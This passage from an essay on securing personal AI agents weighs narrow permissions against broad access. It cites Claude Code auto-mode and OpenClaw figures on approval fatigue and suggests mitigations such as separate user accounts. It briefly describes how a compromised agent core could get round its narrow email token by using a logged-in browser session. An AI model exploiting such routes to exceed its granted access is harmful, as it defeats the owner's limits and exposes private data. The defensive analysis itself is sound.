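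The filter also won't help if the agent runs under the owner's normal user account on a computer where the browser is logged in to the main mailbox, because a hostile core could bypass its own token and use the browser session. The owner would need to run the agent under a separate user account or on another machine, so that the narrow token is its only access to email.

### The case for broad access

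People install personal agents to handle tasks they haven't planned, so they can't list the necessary permissions in advance. An agent limited to one folder and five senders can't find a hotel booking stored elsewhere or reply to a plumber who isn't on the list. If owners have to change the settings for each new task, doing the work themselves may be just as easy.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Steinberger says some of OpenClaw's security work took features away from ordinary users, even though most of that work addressed threats that affect only agents with several users. At Anthropic's business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. They may have been more active to begin with, but fewer interruptions probably helped.

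Users also widen narrow permissions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, and so in practice allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. If users turn off a strict permission system, it may protect them less than a looser one they would have left on.

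These are good reasons not to rely on frequent prompts, but they are weaker arguments against limits that the user sets once and then forgets. Forwarding filters and separate user accounts don't interrupt users with approval requests, so users don't start approving things out of fatigue.

Agents could also ask for approval less often and cover more of the task each time. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. The higher figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't prove that they would spot an attack, because they may reject plans mainly to have the work done differently. A plan such as "I will read this week's email and send one message to the school" is also much easier for most people to judge than a shell command.

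When users widen a permission, the software can limit the change. If someone chooses "always allow" in OpenClaw, the permission applies to the same command in the same folder. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, but leaves them in the settings file for users who return to another mode. These measures still depend on the framework itself not being compromised.

Some people will want one assistant with access to their entire main mailbox, and no permission scope can make that safe if the framework's core is compromised. They can still limit the damage by registering their bank, password manager and other important accounts to a second address that the agent can't reach. A compromised agent could then read years of private correspondence, but it wouldn't see password-reset links for those accounts.
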